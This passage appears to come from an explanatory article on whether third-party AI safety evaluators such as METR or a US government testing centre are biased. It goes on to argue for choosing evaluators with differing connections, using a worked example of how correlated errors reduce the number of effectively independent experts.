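Critics also object to some evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good, many of whose members worry about AI catastrophes. A long-standing fear of AI might make an evaluator too severe, whereas friendship with developers, the other complaint, might make it too lenient. Correcting for a bias requires knowing its direction, so a list of an evaluator's connections is only a starting point.

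METR's past findings are better evidence of whether it is biased than a marriage or a former job. It has criticised several of Anthropic's reports in detail, which an overly lenient evaluator is unlikely to do. It has also repeatedly agreed that the risk was low, so it does not seem to exaggerate the danger. This record does not rule out bias, particularly in unpublished decisions about what to investigate.

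Choosing a government evaluator would not remove the problem. PBS News described the US testing centre's informal reporting to the White House, which has raised doubts about its independence too. Excluding everyone with a connection to a developer would leave very few people who understand the models. It would be better to choose evaluators whose connections differ. Some companies outside the usual group of evaluators already test AI systems for clients. The head of AI at one of them, the defence contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many current evaluations focus on performance and neglect matters such as how often models create software vulnerabilities.

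Two evaluators staffed by former employees of the same few companies might make errors with a correlation of 0.8, and together would count as about 1.1 independent experts. If an equally accurate evaluator from a different field replaced one of them and the correlation fell to 0.2, the pair would count as about 1.7. The regulator could check the new evaluator's accuracy with the same calibration questions it uses to estimate the correlation.
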